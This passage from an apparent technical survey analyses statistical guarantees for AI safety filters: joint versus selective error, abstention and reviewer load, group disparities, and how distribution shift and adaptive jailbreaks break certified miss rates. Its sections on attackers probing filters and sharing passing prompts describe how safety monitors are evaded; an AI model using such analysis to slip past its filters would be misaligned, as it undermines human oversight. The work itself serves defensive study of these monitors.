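The gap matters more on the harmful tasks in Phone-Harm, a benchmark that pairs 150 harmful tasks with 150 harmless ones. There, 4.4% of all steps were harmful and executed (the joint error), but 5.3% of executed steps were harmful (the selective error), so only the joint error would meet the 5% standard. On the full benchmark, the two figures were 2.2% and 2.4%, so both would meet it. The guarantee does not cover the Phone-Harm tasks, because they come from a different source than the calibration data.

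CORA's benefit over the base agents is less clear than it appears from the headline figures. On the harmful tasks, the base agent AutoGLM had a lower joint error without CORA, at 3.6%, but it executed only 44% of steps, compared with 80% for CORA. The paper calls this share the "goal achievement rate", although it counts executed steps, including harmful ones, rather than completed goals. On 20 ordinary tasks, CORA completed eight and AutoGLM six, a difference too small to show an improvement.

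### From one action to a whole task

The steps of a task are not exchangeable. To send money, an agent opens an app, picks a recipient, enters an amount and confirms. The confirmation can't come first, and most of the risk lies in the last steps. Each action also changes the next screen, so one early mistake can make several later actions harmful.

The filter also changes the sequence. If it blocks a tap, the agent may try another route and reach screens that never appeared in the calibration recordings. Feng and colleagues put each task's steps entirely in the calibration data or entirely in the test data. This prevents near-copies from appearing in both, but it does not make the calibration steps independent.

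Rahman and colleagues suggest two ways to get independent cases from tool calls. The developer can draw one field of each role at random from every task, or give the whole task a loss of 1 if any field of that role is both changed and allowed. The second option corresponds to measuring a filter's error rate per conversation.

A bound per action allows far more harm per task. Suppose a task has T actions and εₜ is the probability that action t is both harmful and executed. The expected number of harmful actions in the task is the sum of these probabilities. If their average is ε, the sum is Tε. The chance of at least one harmful action cannot exceed the expected number, so

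P(at least one harmful action) ≤ Tε.

This holds however the actions depend on each other. If they are independent and equally risky, the probability of harm in a task is exactly 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ. If all harm falls in a few tasks in which every action is harmful, it is ε. With a per-action error of 1% and 50 actions, the chance of harm in a task can be from 1% to 50%, and is 39% under independence. At the 2.4% that Feng and colleagues measured, a ten-step task would have a 22% chance of harm under independence.

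To guarantee a 1% risk per task through per-action bounds, the developer would need an error rate of at most 0.02% per action. Showing this at 95% confidence takes about 15,000 independent actions without an error. Certifying the per-task risk directly takes 299 independent tasks without an error.

For live use, the agent must run these 299 tasks with the filter in place. Recordings made without it don't show what the agent would do after a block. Each threshold then needs its own runs, which is a reason to settle on one threshold before the test. (Methods that adjust the threshold while the agent acts rest on different guarantees, which a later section covers.)

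### Errors after the classifier abstains

All these bounds leave out what happens to the cases that the classifier passes on. If u is the abstained share and r is the fallback's error rate on those cases, then

whole-system error = joint error + u × r.

The value of r must come from the abstained cases, which are usually harder than average. It also depends on how many of them reviewers have time to read.

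Suppose a filter receives 10,000 prompts a day, 200 of them harmful. It classifies 9,200 and makes 10 errors, passing 2 harmful prompts and blocking 8 harmless ones. It abstains on the other 800, of which 80 are harmful and 720 harmless. Reviewers misjudge 5% of each kind, but they can read only 400 of these prompts a day, chosen at random.

| Treatment of the 800 prompts | Harmful passed | Harmless blocked | Whole-system error |
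|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers read all 800 | 6 | 44 | 0.50% |
| Reviewers read 400, system refuses the rest | 4 | 386 | 3.90% |
| Reviewers read 400, system passes the rest | 44 | 26 | 0.70% |
| Reviewers read 400, filter decides the rest | 14 | 44 | 0.58% |

The last row assumes that the filter's best guess is wrong on 25% of the remaining harmful prompts and 5% of the harmless ones. With 400 reviews a day, this option has the lowest total error. But the filter's own joint error rises from 0.10% to 0.38%, which would exceed a 0.2% limit that the other three options meet. Certifying the filter alone can therefore lead to choosing a worse system.

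Refusing by default passes the fewest harmful prompts and blocks the most harmless ones. Passing by default makes total error look small because harm is rare, but it lets through 22% of harmful prompts. In general, abstaining reduces total error only on cases where the fallback is wrong less often than the classifier would be.

A developer can certify the whole system by following a random sample of prompts through to the final decision and applying the exact bound to the outcomes. The test must run at the normal workload, because a backlog changes the fallback. The labels must also come from someone other than the reviewers, whose decisions would otherwise be correct by definition.

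Abstention can leave people with a lot of work even when the verdicts are good. Jung and colleagues motivate their judge with the task of evaluating a million pairs of replies. In their chatbot experiment, the judge answered 63.2% of pairs. At that rate, people would still have to judge 368,000 of the million.

### Unequal errors between groups

Abstaining can lower the overall error while making verdicts worse for some groups. In this made-up example, a classifier abstains on half the cases in each group.

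| Group | Error without abstention | Error among answered cases |
|---|---|---|
| A (900 cases) | 90 of 900, or 10% | 9 of 450, or 2% |
| B (100 cases) | 30 of 100, or 30% | 20 of 50, or 40% |
| Both | 120 of 1,000, or 12% | 29 of 500, or 5.8% |

The classifier makes most of its mistakes in group A with low confidence, so it abstains on them, but it makes most of its mistakes in group B with high confidence.

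Jones, Sagawa and colleagues found this kind of pattern in real data in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020). They tested models on five datasets where models tend to learn misleading shortcuts. For example, a model that looks for fluid around the lungs in X-rays may learn to recognise the chest tubes used to treat it. It then misses patients who have the fluid but no tube, who may not have been treated yet.

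On all five datasets, average accuracy rose as the classifier abstained more. On CelebA, where the classifier identified hair colour in photographs, accuracy for the worst group fell. On CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled for toxicity, the worst group's accuracy sometimes rose a little and sometimes fell. On MultiNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, abstaining on half the cases raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, but raised the next-worst group's more, from 77% to 95%.

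Jones and colleagues compared these results with a hypothetical classifier that makes the same number of correct and incorrect predictions but spreads its abstentions without regard to group. The real classifiers did substantially worse than the hypothetical one on the worst group. Changing the confidence measure gave similar results.

Training models to have similar accuracy across groups before they abstain helped more. Abstaining then improved accuracy for every group. This method requires group labels during training, which developers do not always have.

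Separate thresholds for each group require the system to know a prompt's group when it arrives, which is impossible if the group depends on the true label, as with toxic comments that mention Christianity. The developer can instead use one threshold for everyone and accept it only if the error bound for every group is within the limit. If the developer tests thresholds from strictest to loosest and stops at the first that fails, each group's bound can use the full δ, because a threshold that puts a group's true error rate above the limit can pass only if that group's bound is wrong. With a 5% limit and δ = 5%, every group needs at least 59 answered calibration cases, and one group with many confident errors can prevent the system from answering anyone.

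## How does a change in deployed traffic break the guarantee?

If deployed traffic differs from the calibration set, the error rate can exceed its certified limit, and the calibration data would not show it. How far the error rate can rise depends on what has changed, by how much, and whether someone is choosing inputs to defeat the filter.

### Where the proof fails

The rank argument uses 99 calibration prompts and one new prompt, and sets the threshold at the 90th smallest nonconformity score. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) isolates the step of the proof that needs exchangeability. Call a prompt "strange" if its score is among the ten largest of the 100. At most ten prompts can be strange, so the 100 probabilities of being strange add up to at most ten, whatever the data. Exchangeability makes these probabilities equal, which limits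 the new prompt's probability to 10%. Without exchangeability, the sum is still at most ten, but the new prompt's probability can be anything up to 100%.

Suppose the calibration prompts date from March, and a new jailbreak makes up 30% of traffic in April. The filter is so wrong about these prompts that their nonconformity scores exceed all 99 calibration scores. The other 70% of traffic is unchanged. The probability that a new prompt ranks last rises from 1% to about 31%. The prediction set omits the true label with probability 30% + 70% × 10%, or 37%, so set coverage falls from 90% to 63%.

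The binomial bounds behind a certificate limit the error rate only for the traffic that produced the calibration cases. If those cases came from March, the certificate is still correct for March, but it doesn't limit the error rate in April because the calculation includes nothing about April's traffic.

### Four kinds of change

| Change | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence ("label shift") | The kinds of harmful prompt and of benign prompt | The usual harmful prompts rise from 0.1% to 20% of traffic |
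| Inputs ("covariate shift") | The correct label of any given prompt | The chatbot starts accepting uploaded documents |
| Label given the input ("concept shift") | The prompts | The operator bans advice that it used to allow |
| Mix of groups or attack types | The prompts within each group | Attackers switch from role-play to encoded text |

These categories overlap, and one event can cause several changes at once. Any of them except a pure change in prevalence can break a certificate for the miss rate.

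Uploaded documents make prompts longer. Suppose the filter reads only the beginning of a long prompt, so it misses 80% of the harmful prompts above its length limit and 0.2% of the others. If 1% of the harmful calibration prompts exceed the limit, the miss rate is 1.0%. If uploads raise that share to 30% in deployment, the miss rate is 24%, even though neither the filter nor any prompt's label has changed.

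In the earlier worked example, the gaming platform's filter passed 3 of 1,000 harmful prompts. Suppose a new policy bans 200 of the prompts that annotators had marked as benign, and the filter passes 180 of them. The miss rate on the same sample rises from 0.3% to 183/1,200, or 15%. The prompts and their scores haven't changed, so no amount of unlabelled traffic would reveal the problem. But the operator knows about the policy change and can relabel the old sample.

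A change in the mix of attack types can change the filter's overall miss rate even if its miss rate on each type stays the same. If the filter misses 0.2% of role-play attacks and 9% of encoded ones, its overall miss rate is 1.0% when role-play makes up 91% of attacks and 4.6% when the two types are equally common.

### When only the prevalence changes

When only the share of harmful prompts changes, the miss rate and the false-block rate stay the same, so certificates for both remain valid. The error rates among passed cases and among blocked cases do change. The table shows a filter that passes 5% of harmful prompts and 90% of benign ones, blocks 85% of harmful prompts and 0.1% of benign ones, and sends the rest to review.

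| Prevalence | Miss rate | Error among passed | Error among blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 0.006% | 54% |
| 1% | 5% | 0.06% | 10% |
| 5% | 5% | 0.3% | 2.2% |
| 20% | 5% | 1.4% | 0.5% |

From the top row to the bottom, the error among passed cases grows by a factor of almost 250. A certificate that this error is at most 0.1% would become false once prevalence exceeded about 1.8%. The error among blocked cases grows as prevalence falls, and it would exceed a 5% limit at a prevalence below about 2.2%. The selective error, which counts both kinds of mistake, rises here from about 0.1% to 1.2%.

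However, prevalence seldom changes on its own. A surge of harmful prompts may well come from one popular jailbreak, in which case the mix of attacks also changes and the guarantee on the miss rate no longer holds.

### How much damage a small shift can do

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Suppose this distance is at most ε between calibration traffic and deployed traffic, where each case is a prompt paired with its correct label. Let c be the answered share and s the selective error on calibration traffic, with s at most α. The classifier then answers a fraction sc of all calibration cases wrongly and a fraction (1 − s)c correctly.

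In deployment, the fraction of wrong answers is at most sc + ε, and the fraction of right answers is at least (1 − s)c − ε. The selective error is highest when both limits are reached, which leaves the answered share at c. Therefore

selective error in deployment ≤ (sc + ε)/c ≤ α + ε/c.

The bound applies only if the filter is frozen, its threshold is fixed, and the certificate holds for the calibration traffic. The bound is uninformative once it exceeds 100%. With α = 5%, it gives these limits.

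| Answered share | ε = 1% | ε = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6.3% | 11.3% |
| 20% | 10% | 30% |
| 5% | 25% | no limit |

A filter that answers few cases is more vulnerable to a change in traffic, even if it abstains to avoid errors, because the same amount of changed traffic can make up a larger share of its answers.

The same argument bounds the deployed miss rate by m + ε/π, where m is the miss rate and π the prevalence of harmful prompts, both on calibration traffic. The policy change above relabelled 0.4% of traffic. At a prevalence of 2%, the bound allows a rise of 20 percentage points in the miss rate, and the actual rise was 15. When only 0.1% of traffic is harmful, attackers can replace all of it with a new jailbreak that the classifier misses, which raises the miss rate from 1% to 100% but shifts overall traffic by just 0.1%. An operator who wants a useful bound on the miss rate therefore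 has to limit the distance between calibration and deployed traffic among harmful prompts alone.

These are worst cases. When prevalence rises from 0.1% to 20%, the distance is almost 20%, so the formula would allow an error of up to 22% among passed cases, but the error reached only 1.4%.

For set coverage, the loss is at most ε if all calibration cases come from one distribution, as *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) explains. Barber and colleagues allow every calibration case to come from a different distribution. For independent cases, their bound on the loss is

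2 × (d₁ + … + dₙ) / (n + 1),

where dᵢ is the distance between the distribution of calibration case i and that of the new case. With a single calibration distribution this is nearly twice as large as the simpler bound, but it also covers gradual drift. If the distribution moves by 0.01% with each case, the bound for 1,000 calibration cases is a loss of 10 percentage points, and for 2,000 it is 20. Collecting more data from further back can therefore weaken the guarantee. (The paper reduces the loss by giving older cases less weight.)

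Barber and colleagues also prove a sharper version that compares only the nonconformity scores. If users start asking about a different film but the scores keep the same distribution, the guarantee is unaffected. The bound for selective error is likewise unaffected if the probabilities of a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention stay the same, since its proof uses only those probabilities.

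Their experiments show how much less reliable prediction intervals, which are ranges meant to contain a number, can become on real data. On records of electricity transfers between two Australian states, standard 90% intervals contained the true value 85.2% of the time, compared with 89.9% when the same records were randomly shuffled. In another experiment, a model predicted the change in Democratic votes in US counties. Its 90% intervals, calibrated on counties in the Eastern time zone, contained the true value for only 74.3% of counties in the rest of the country.

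An operator can rarely estimate ε. According to *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, estimating the total variation distance is impractical without knowing the two densities. For a filter, the estimate would also require labels from deployed traffic. The operator also cannot know in advance whether a shift will make cases easier or harder.

### Zhou and Wang's audit

Zhou and Wang measured how often thresholds exceed their error limits with and without a shift. They compared thresholds chosen by observed error with thresholds certified by the Hoeffding, Clopper–Pearson and betting bounds, all with δ = 10%.

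In the basic simulation, each calibration set had 200 cases, and 10%, 30% or 50% of all cases were errors before any abstention. The uncorrected thresholds exceeded a 5% target in 49% to 73% of trials. The certified thresholds never exceeded their targets in 2,700 runs across all settings, but often because the classifier abstained on every case.

A second simulation used six groups that differed in how common errors were and how well the score detected them. In one version, every group appeared in both the calibration and the test data. In the other, the researchers calibrated on three groups and tested on the remaining three. The table gives the share of 100 trials in which the selective error on the test data exceeded the target. The last column uses a stricter rule, which computes a threshold for each calibration group and applies the strictest one.

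| Method | Target | Random split | Groups held out | Held out, strictest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson | 5% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 10% | 0% | 27% | 1% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 20% | 1% | 30% | 7% |
| Betting | 10% | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| Betting | 20% | 1% | 29% | 3% |
| Observed error only | 10% | 49% | 49% | 22% |

Across the three targets, the two certified rules failed in at most 1% of trials with random splits and in 9% to 30% with held-out groups. Since δ allows failures in 10% of trials, the results at the 5% target are not clear evidence of a problem. At the 10% and 20% targets, the Clopper–Pearson failures are far too frequent to be due to chance. Both kinds of split used the same data and bounds, so the cause must be the broken assumption.

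The real data were recordings of seven types of machine, including some faulty machines, and photographs mixed with images from seven generators. With random splits, uncorrected thresholds exceeded their limits in 20% to 68% of trials on the sounds and 34% to 52% on the images, while certified thresholds did so in at most 2%. With three image generators held out, the Clopper–Pearson threshold exceeded its limit in 2% of trials at a 10% target and 6% at a 20% target, both within δ. With machine types held out, it did so in 18% to 26% of trials at a 40% target for three of the four scores tested.

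The failures were concentrated in test sets that contained the hardest groups. At the 20% target for images, the threshold never failed when the test set contained at most one of the three hardest generators. It failed in 21% of trials with two of them and in every trial with all three. Only one of the 35 possible choices of three generators includes all the hardest ones, which helps to explain the low average failure rate. Among the machines, the threshold failed in 63% of trials with valves in the test set and in none of the others. The detector could hardly recognise valve faults. A pooled certificate bounds an average over the calibration mix, so it can hold despite many errors on a hard group, then fail when that group makes up more of the traffic.

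The strictest-threshold rule removed most of the failures, but in the simulation with a 10% target, it cut the answered share under Clopper–Pearson from 62% to 2%. Part of this drop comes from the smaller calibration sample in each group. The rule also provides no guarantee for new groups, which may be harder than any in the calibration set.

These detectors are much simpler than a chatbot filter, and the sound detector was barely better than chance, so their failure rates are a poor guide to those of a safety filter. But the same kind of failure can occur whenever some groups of inputs are harder to classify than others, as is true of jailbreak types.

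### Why an attacker is worse than drift

Ordinary drift has no particular connection to the filter's errors, since users may turn to a new topic that the filter handles better or worse than the old one. An attacker looks for inputs that the filter gets wrong, so an attack shifts the traffic towards those inputs. In the image experiment, a random choice of three generators includes all the hardest ones one time in 35, but a forger who can test images against the detector would always choose them.

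An attacker can still find harmful prompts that pass a classifier with a certified miss rate of 1%. If each new harmful prompt has an independent 1% chance of passing, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. The attacker can then share the prompt that passed. If copies of it come to make up 30% of all harmful prompts, the miss rate rises to 30% + 70% × 1%, or about 31%. If harmful prompts are 0.1% of traffic, this shift changes only 0.03% of all traffic, or three prompts in 10,000.

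A fresh calibration set doesn't solve the problem, because the traffic depends on the filter. Suppose the operator labels April's attacks and certifies a new threshold that stops them. People designed those attacks against the old threshold, so they will design different ones once the new threshold is in use, and the calibration set will be out of date again. Attackers may adapt to a public chatbot's new threshold within hours, which is less time than it takes to label a thousand harmful prompts.

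*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives the same reason for doubting defences calibrated on a fixed set of attacks, and cites earlier findings that jailbreak detectors perform worse on new attacks. Its method is designed to recognise when a stream of attacks comes from an unknown source. The guarantees assume that the developers froze the detector before the stream began and that the prompts from each source are independent of the detector. An attacker who adjusts each prompt after seeing the last response also violates this independence assumption.

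The certificate for the false-block rate is less vulnerable to attackers. If they send only harmful prompts, the benign prompts of ordinary users don't change, so the certificate still holds unless the operator changes the threshold in response to the attack.

### What can still be bounded

A claim about future traffic needs an assumption that limits how much that traffic can differ from the calibration data. One option is to limit the density ratio, so that no kind of labelled prompt is more than B times as common in deployment as in calibration. The joint error is then at most B times its certified limit, because every error is at most B times as common. If the same condition holds among harmful prompts, the miss rate is also at most B times its certified limit.

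For selective error, the limit is Bαc/c′, where c and c′ are the answered shares before and after the change in traffic. The operator can measure c′ without labels. If B = 2, α = 5% and the answered share falls from 80% to 60%, the selective error is at most 13.3%.

Such a bound grows in proportion to α, so it is much tighter than α + ε/c when α is small. Barber and colleagues give a version for set coverage. If a fraction ε of the calibration set is contaminated and the rest comes from the deployed distribution, the sets miss the true label with probability at most α/(1 − ε). For example, if 20% of calibration prompts came from employees trying out the chatbot, a 5% limit becomes 6.25%. The bound helps only when the calibration set contains material that deployed traffic lacks. If deployed traffic contains a jailbreak that could not have appeared in calibration, the density ratio has no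 upper limit and the bound is useless.

Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) ask in *Certify or Refuse* when a system can guarantee both a maximum selective error and a minimum answered share after the inputs change. They assume that correct labels for given inputs stay the same and that the density ratio has a known upper limit. They prove that if the ratio itself is unknown, no procedure can match the precision available when it is known, however much data the developer collects. Long prompts rarely repeat, so a sample of new traffic may share no prompt with the labelled sample. Without further assumptions, the developer can't tell whether the prompts that the filter gets wrong are more common in the new traffic.

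In a test with 1,024 simulated settings, the method issued a certificate in 583 when it was given the exact ratio, but in only eight when it had to estimate the ratio for a list of input types fixed in advance. None of these certificates was violated. Three methods that don't guarantee both promises broke them more often than chance would explain in 40, 108 and 662 settings, respectively. When the data changed from SQuAD to NewsQA, two real sets of reading questions, the method issued no certificates.

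A developer who expects the mix of attacks to change can certify the miss rate for each known type separately. Any mixture of those types then has a miss rate no higher than the largest of the bounds. If a share q of harmful prompts comes from unknown types or from attackers who adapt to the filter, and the largest bound is m, then

miss rate ≤ (1 − q)m + q.

With m = 1% and q = 5%, the limit is about 6%. The weakness is that q is hard to measure, because the filter's own records don't show which harmful prompts it failed to recognise. An operator would have to estimate q by labelling a random sample of passed prompts, and that estimate would apply only to past traffic.

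### Can data show that exchangeability holds?

A permutation test, like the one in Punjabi's audit of paraphrases, can provide evidence against exchangeability. An operator could calculate the difference between the average harm scores in March and April, shuffle all the prompts between the two months 999 times, and see where the real difference ranks among the shuffled ones. A difference among the largest 5% is a reason to reject exchangeability. The test also works with any other statistic chosen in advance.

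A test's failure to reject exchangeability cannot certify that it holds. *DOMIC* (Kang and Seo, 2026), a paper on detecting changes in time series, gives a short proof. Ten different prompts have 3,628,800 possible orders, and a process that picks one of these orders uniformly at random is exchangeable. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate can therefore reject at most 181,440 of them. A process that always produces the same order is as far from exchangeable as possible, but the test never rejects it if that order is among the remaining 95% or more.

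A process with only one possible outcome is an extreme case. A test aimed at a particular kind of drift can be good at detecting that drift, but passing it means only that the test found no drift of that kind. A comparison of average scores would almost certainly miss three new jailbreak prompts in 10,000. It would also miss a change of policy, because the scores stay the same, and it cannot detect drift in traffic that has yet to arrive.

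An operator also cannot make a certificate safe by issuing it only after a test of exchangeability. Kang and Seo use such a test to choose between two ways of calibrating their detector, and they point out that their proofs no longer cover the result. If the test misses a departure from exchangeability, the error rate can change by an amount that the test does not limit. For a filter, δ covers only the chance of an unlucky calibration set, not a shift that the test missed.

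Rejecting exchangeability doesn't show that the guarantee has failed badly. Barber and colleagues describe labels whose probability alternates between two slightly different values. If every odd-numbered prompt has a 49% chance of being harmful and every even-numbered one has a 51% chance, a test on a long enough stream will almost certainly reject exchangeability. Yet their bound limits the loss of set coverage to four percentage points.

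## Can the threshold be corrected for a shift?

A developer can correct a threshold for a shift by giving more weight to the calibration cases that resemble deployed traffic. This restores the guarantee if only the inputs have changed and the developer knows how they changed. If the correct labels have changed as well, the developer needs new labels. If nobody knows what has changed, the developer can only set a threshold strict enough for the worst case, which can make the classifier abstain on most inputs.

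### Weighting the calibration cases

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, introduced weighted conformal prediction for changes in the inputs. Let w(x) be the density ratio of prompt x, meaning how much more likely x is in deployment than in the calibration set. When a new prompt x arrives, calibration prompt xᵢ gets the weight

pᵢ = w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x)).

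The new prompt's weight is w(x) divided by the same total. Its nonconformity score is unknown, so the method treats it as infinite. The threshold q is the smallest score for which the prompts scoring q or less have a total weight of at least 1 − α. If every density ratio is 1, each weight is 1/(n + 1), and q is the ordinary conformal threshold.

Suppose 20% of calibration prompts are long, but after the chatbot starts accepting uploaded documents, 60% of deployed prompts are long. The density ratio is 0.6/0.2 = 3 for long prompts and 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for short ones. The table shows five calibration prompts, with a loose target of α = 40% because the sample is so small.

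| Prompt | Nonconformity score | Density ratio | Weight if the new prompt is short | Weight if the new prompt is long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (short) | 0.10 | 0.5 | 9.1% | 6.25% |
| 2 (short) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 9.1% | 6.25% |
| 3 (short) | 0.40 | 0.5 | 9.1% | 6.25% |
| 4 (short) | 0.55 | 0.5 | 9.1% | 6.25% |
| 5 (long) | 0.80 | 3 | 54.5% | 37.5% |
| New prompt | infinite | 0.5 or 3 | 9.1% | 37.5% |

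Without the correction, each prompt has a weight of 1/6. The first four weights add up to 67%, so q is 0.55, and the filter abstains only on harm scores between 0.45 and 0.55. With the correction, the first four add up to at most 36%, so q rises to 0.80 and the filter abstains on all harm scores from 0.20 to 0.80. At α = 30%, it would abstain on every long prompt, because the five calibration weights for a long prompt add up to only 62.5%, less than the required 70%.

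The proof adapts the rank argument. Suppose we see all six prompts but don't know which one is new. If they are exchangeable, each has a 1/6 chance of being the new one. If the new prompt comes from a different distribution, prompt i's chance is proportional to w(xᵢ), so the weights pᵢ replace 1/6.

This argument requires that the correct label of any given prompt has the same distribution in deployment as in calibration, and that every kind of prompt in deployment could have appeared in the calibration set. If the calibration set could contain only short prompts, reweighting them would not show how the filter handles long ones.

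Weighting also makes the threshold more variable, because a few heavy cases largely determine it. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is

(w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ))² / (w(x₁)² + … + w(xₙ)²).

For the five prompts this is 25/10, or 2.5, so the correction costs about half the sample.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with a target set coverage of 90%. Ordinary conformal intervals contained the true value 90.2% of the time without a shift and 82.2% with an artificial shift in the inputs. Weighting by the true density ratio raised coverage under the shift to 90.8%. These weighted results varied more between random splits than the results without a shift, by about as much as expected from the smaller effective sample size.

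### Estimating the density ratio

An operator seldom knows the density ratio but can estimate it from unlabelled traffic. The usual method is to train a second classifier, a domain classifier, to tell calibration prompts from prompts seen in deployment. If this classifier gives prompt x a probability p of coming from deployment, the estimated ratio is p/(1 − p), up to a constant factor that cancels in the weights.

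In the wing experiment, estimated ratios gave 91.0% set coverage, about as good as the true ratios. The test conditions made estimation easier, since the data had only five input variables and the researchers had created the shift with a formula that one of their two domain classifiers could fit exactly.

A wrong ratio weakens the guarantee. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) cites a bound by Lei and Candès, under which set coverage falls by at most half the average absolute error of the estimated ratios over calibration traffic. Suppose the operator above believes that 40% of deployed prompts are long, when the true share is 60%. The estimated ratios are then 2 for long prompts and 0.75 for short ones, instead of 3 and 0.5. Their average error is 20% × 1 + 80% × 0.25, or 0.4, so set coverage can fall by up to 20 percentage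 points. With no correction, the bound is 40 points. An operator can't compute this bound in practice, because it depends on the true ratio.

### The collapse on safety classifiers

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, applied estimated weights to four classifiers after a shift detector raised an alarm. The domain classifier was a logistic regression on embeddings, which are lists of numbers (here 768 to 4,096 per list) that a model uses to represent a text internally. Leong limited the estimated ratios to between 0.1 and 10 for stability.

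For three of the four classifiers, the domain classifier separated the 300 calibration prompts from the new ones perfectly. It estimated a near-zero probability that any calibration prompt was new, so every estimated ratio was at the minimum of 0.1. All the calibration prompts therefore had the same weight, as if there had been no correction. The table shows set coverage for harmful prompts that a language model had paraphrased, with a target of 90%.

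| Classifier | Before the shift | After, unweighted | After, weighted | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91.0% | 39.5% | 78.5% | 46 |
| Text-Moderation | 88.0% | 36.5% | 37.0% | 300 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89.0% | 17.5% | 19.0% | 300 |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 19.0% | 19.5% | 300 |

The effective sample size is misleading here. A value of 300 out of 300 normally means the correction didn't reduce precision, but in this case it means there was no correction. An operator should therefore also check how many weights are at the floor.

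One cause of the collapse is that the embeddings have more dimensions than there are training prompts. Leong randomly split benign prompts for Text-Moderation into two groups, so there was no shift to detect. The domain classifier still reached 94% accuracy on its training prompts, but it was close to chance on others. About 30% of the weights fell to the floor.

In one test, where the new prompts were jailbreaks from public collections, reducing the embeddings to 32 dimensions kept the weights from collapsing. The reduction used principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. Set coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. The effective sample size for Llama Guard was about 20, so its threshold is roughly as unreliable as one computed from 20 prompts. With 64 dimensions the weights collapsed for ShieldGemma,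 and with 128 they collapsed for both. Leong did not measure whether the reduction restores set coverage for the other kinds of shift.

These gains don't show that the corrected filters work. All the calibration prompts were benign and all the new ones were harmful, so the labels changed along with the inputs, and weighted conformal prediction has no guarantee for that case. The implementation also gives the new prompt a fixed weight of 1 instead of its own density ratio. When all the other weights are 0.1, this alone raises the threshold from about the 90th percentile of the calibration scores to the 93rd, which explains at least part of the small gains among the collapsed classifiers.

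Leong also did not measure how often the filters abstained. Set coverage counts every two-label set as a success, so some of the improvement may come from sending more prompts to reviewers. On the public jailbreaks, weighting raised DeBERTa's set coverage to 98.5%, above the 91% it had before the shift. A correction that made the prediction sets too large would have this effect.

### From weights to a certificate

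Weighted conformal prediction bounds the coverage of prediction sets, on average over calibration sets. To get a certificate for selective error, a developer can use rejection sampling, keeping each calibration case with probability w(x)/B, where B is the largest value of the density ratio w(x). If the ratio is correct, the kept cases are a random sample from the deployed distribution, so the exact binomial bound applies to the ones the classifier answers.

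In the example with long prompts, B is 3. The developer keeps every long prompt and one in six short ones, which together make up a third of the calibration set. In general, the expected number of cases falls by a factor of B, and the loss is large when a rare group grows. Pournaderi considers a group that makes up 0.05% of calibration data and 1% of deployed traffic. Its density ratio is about 21, so rejection sampling discards 95% of the data, although very little of the traffic has changed.

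Pournaderi proves that a weighted threshold with a stricter target can limit the error of prediction sets with probability 1 − δ while using every case. The main penalty depends on the average density ratio within the fraction α of deployed traffic where the ratio is largest. In the example, with α = 5%, this average is 5.2 instead of 21. The smaller penalty is possible partly because the growing group's share of deployed traffic is below the permitted error rate. If the group were a new jailbreak, the prediction sets could be wrong on every prompt in it and still meet the 5% target.

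### Correcting for prevalence

Angelopoulos and colleagues use the same weighting when only the prevalence changes, but with weights that depend on the label instead of the input. If prevalence moves from π to π′, harmful cases get a weight of π′/π and benign cases get (1 − π′)/(1 − π). For a rise from 2% to 10%, the weights are 5 and 0.92. The developer needs to estimate only one number, so high-dimensional embeddings are not a problem.

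A developer who has certified the miss rate and the false-block rate separately often doesn't need the weights. Both certificates remain valid when only the prevalence changes, so the developer can recompute the share of passed prompts that are harmful. If the miss rate is at most 1% and at least 90% of benign prompts pass, that share is at most about 0.02% at a prevalence of 2%, and at most about 0.12% at a prevalence of 10%.

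The operator can estimate the new prevalence from the share of traffic that the filter blocks. If the filter blocks a fraction t of harmful prompts and f of benign ones, then

π′ = (share blocked − f) / (t − f).

With t = 85%, f = 0.1% and 8.6% of traffic blocked, the estimated prevalence is 10%. But the formula works only if the filter still catches 85% of harmful prompts. If the true prevalence stays at 10% but attackers switch to a jailbreak that the filter blocks only 10% of the time, the filter will block about 1.1% of traffic and the estimate will fall to 1.2%, so the correction would loosen the threshold during an attack.

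*Available Guardrails* tested corrections on CLINC150, a set of requests to a virtual assistant. A classifier sorts each request by what the user wants, and requests that fit none of the categories are out of scope. One test raised the share of out-of-scope requests from 6.25% in the original pool to 30%. A separate test left the inputs unchanged and turned some of the classifier's confident right answers into errors. The target precision (the share of answers that are right) was 90%.

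| Change | Correction | Precision | Answered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% out of scope | none | 75.3% | not reported |
| 30% out of scope | exact ratio | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| 30% out of scope | estimated ratio | 86.7% | 68.7% |
| Labels changed, 5% severity | fresh labels | 91.3% | 51.7% |
| Labels changed, 10% severity | fresh labels | nothing certified | 0% |

The old threshold gave a selective error of almost 25%, two and a half times the target. Rejection sampling with the exact ratio met the target, but the classifier answered fewer than half the requests. With an estimated ratio, it answered more requests but missed the target. It answered more because the threshold was too loose, so the larger share is not an advantage of using the estimate.

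When the inputs stay the same and the labels change, the density ratio of every input is 1, so reweighting changes nothing. At 5% severity, fresh labels restored the precision but roughly halved the share of inputs answered. At 10% severity, no run produced a certificate even with fresh labels. The experiment placed the new errors among the most confident answers, so a stricter threshold would not have removed them.

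### Guarding against the worst case

A developer who can't estimate the shift may still assume that no density ratio exceeds B. Joint error then grows at most B-fold, so the developer can calibrate for a target of α/B. Pournaderi calls this a conservative baseline because the deployed error is typically far below α.

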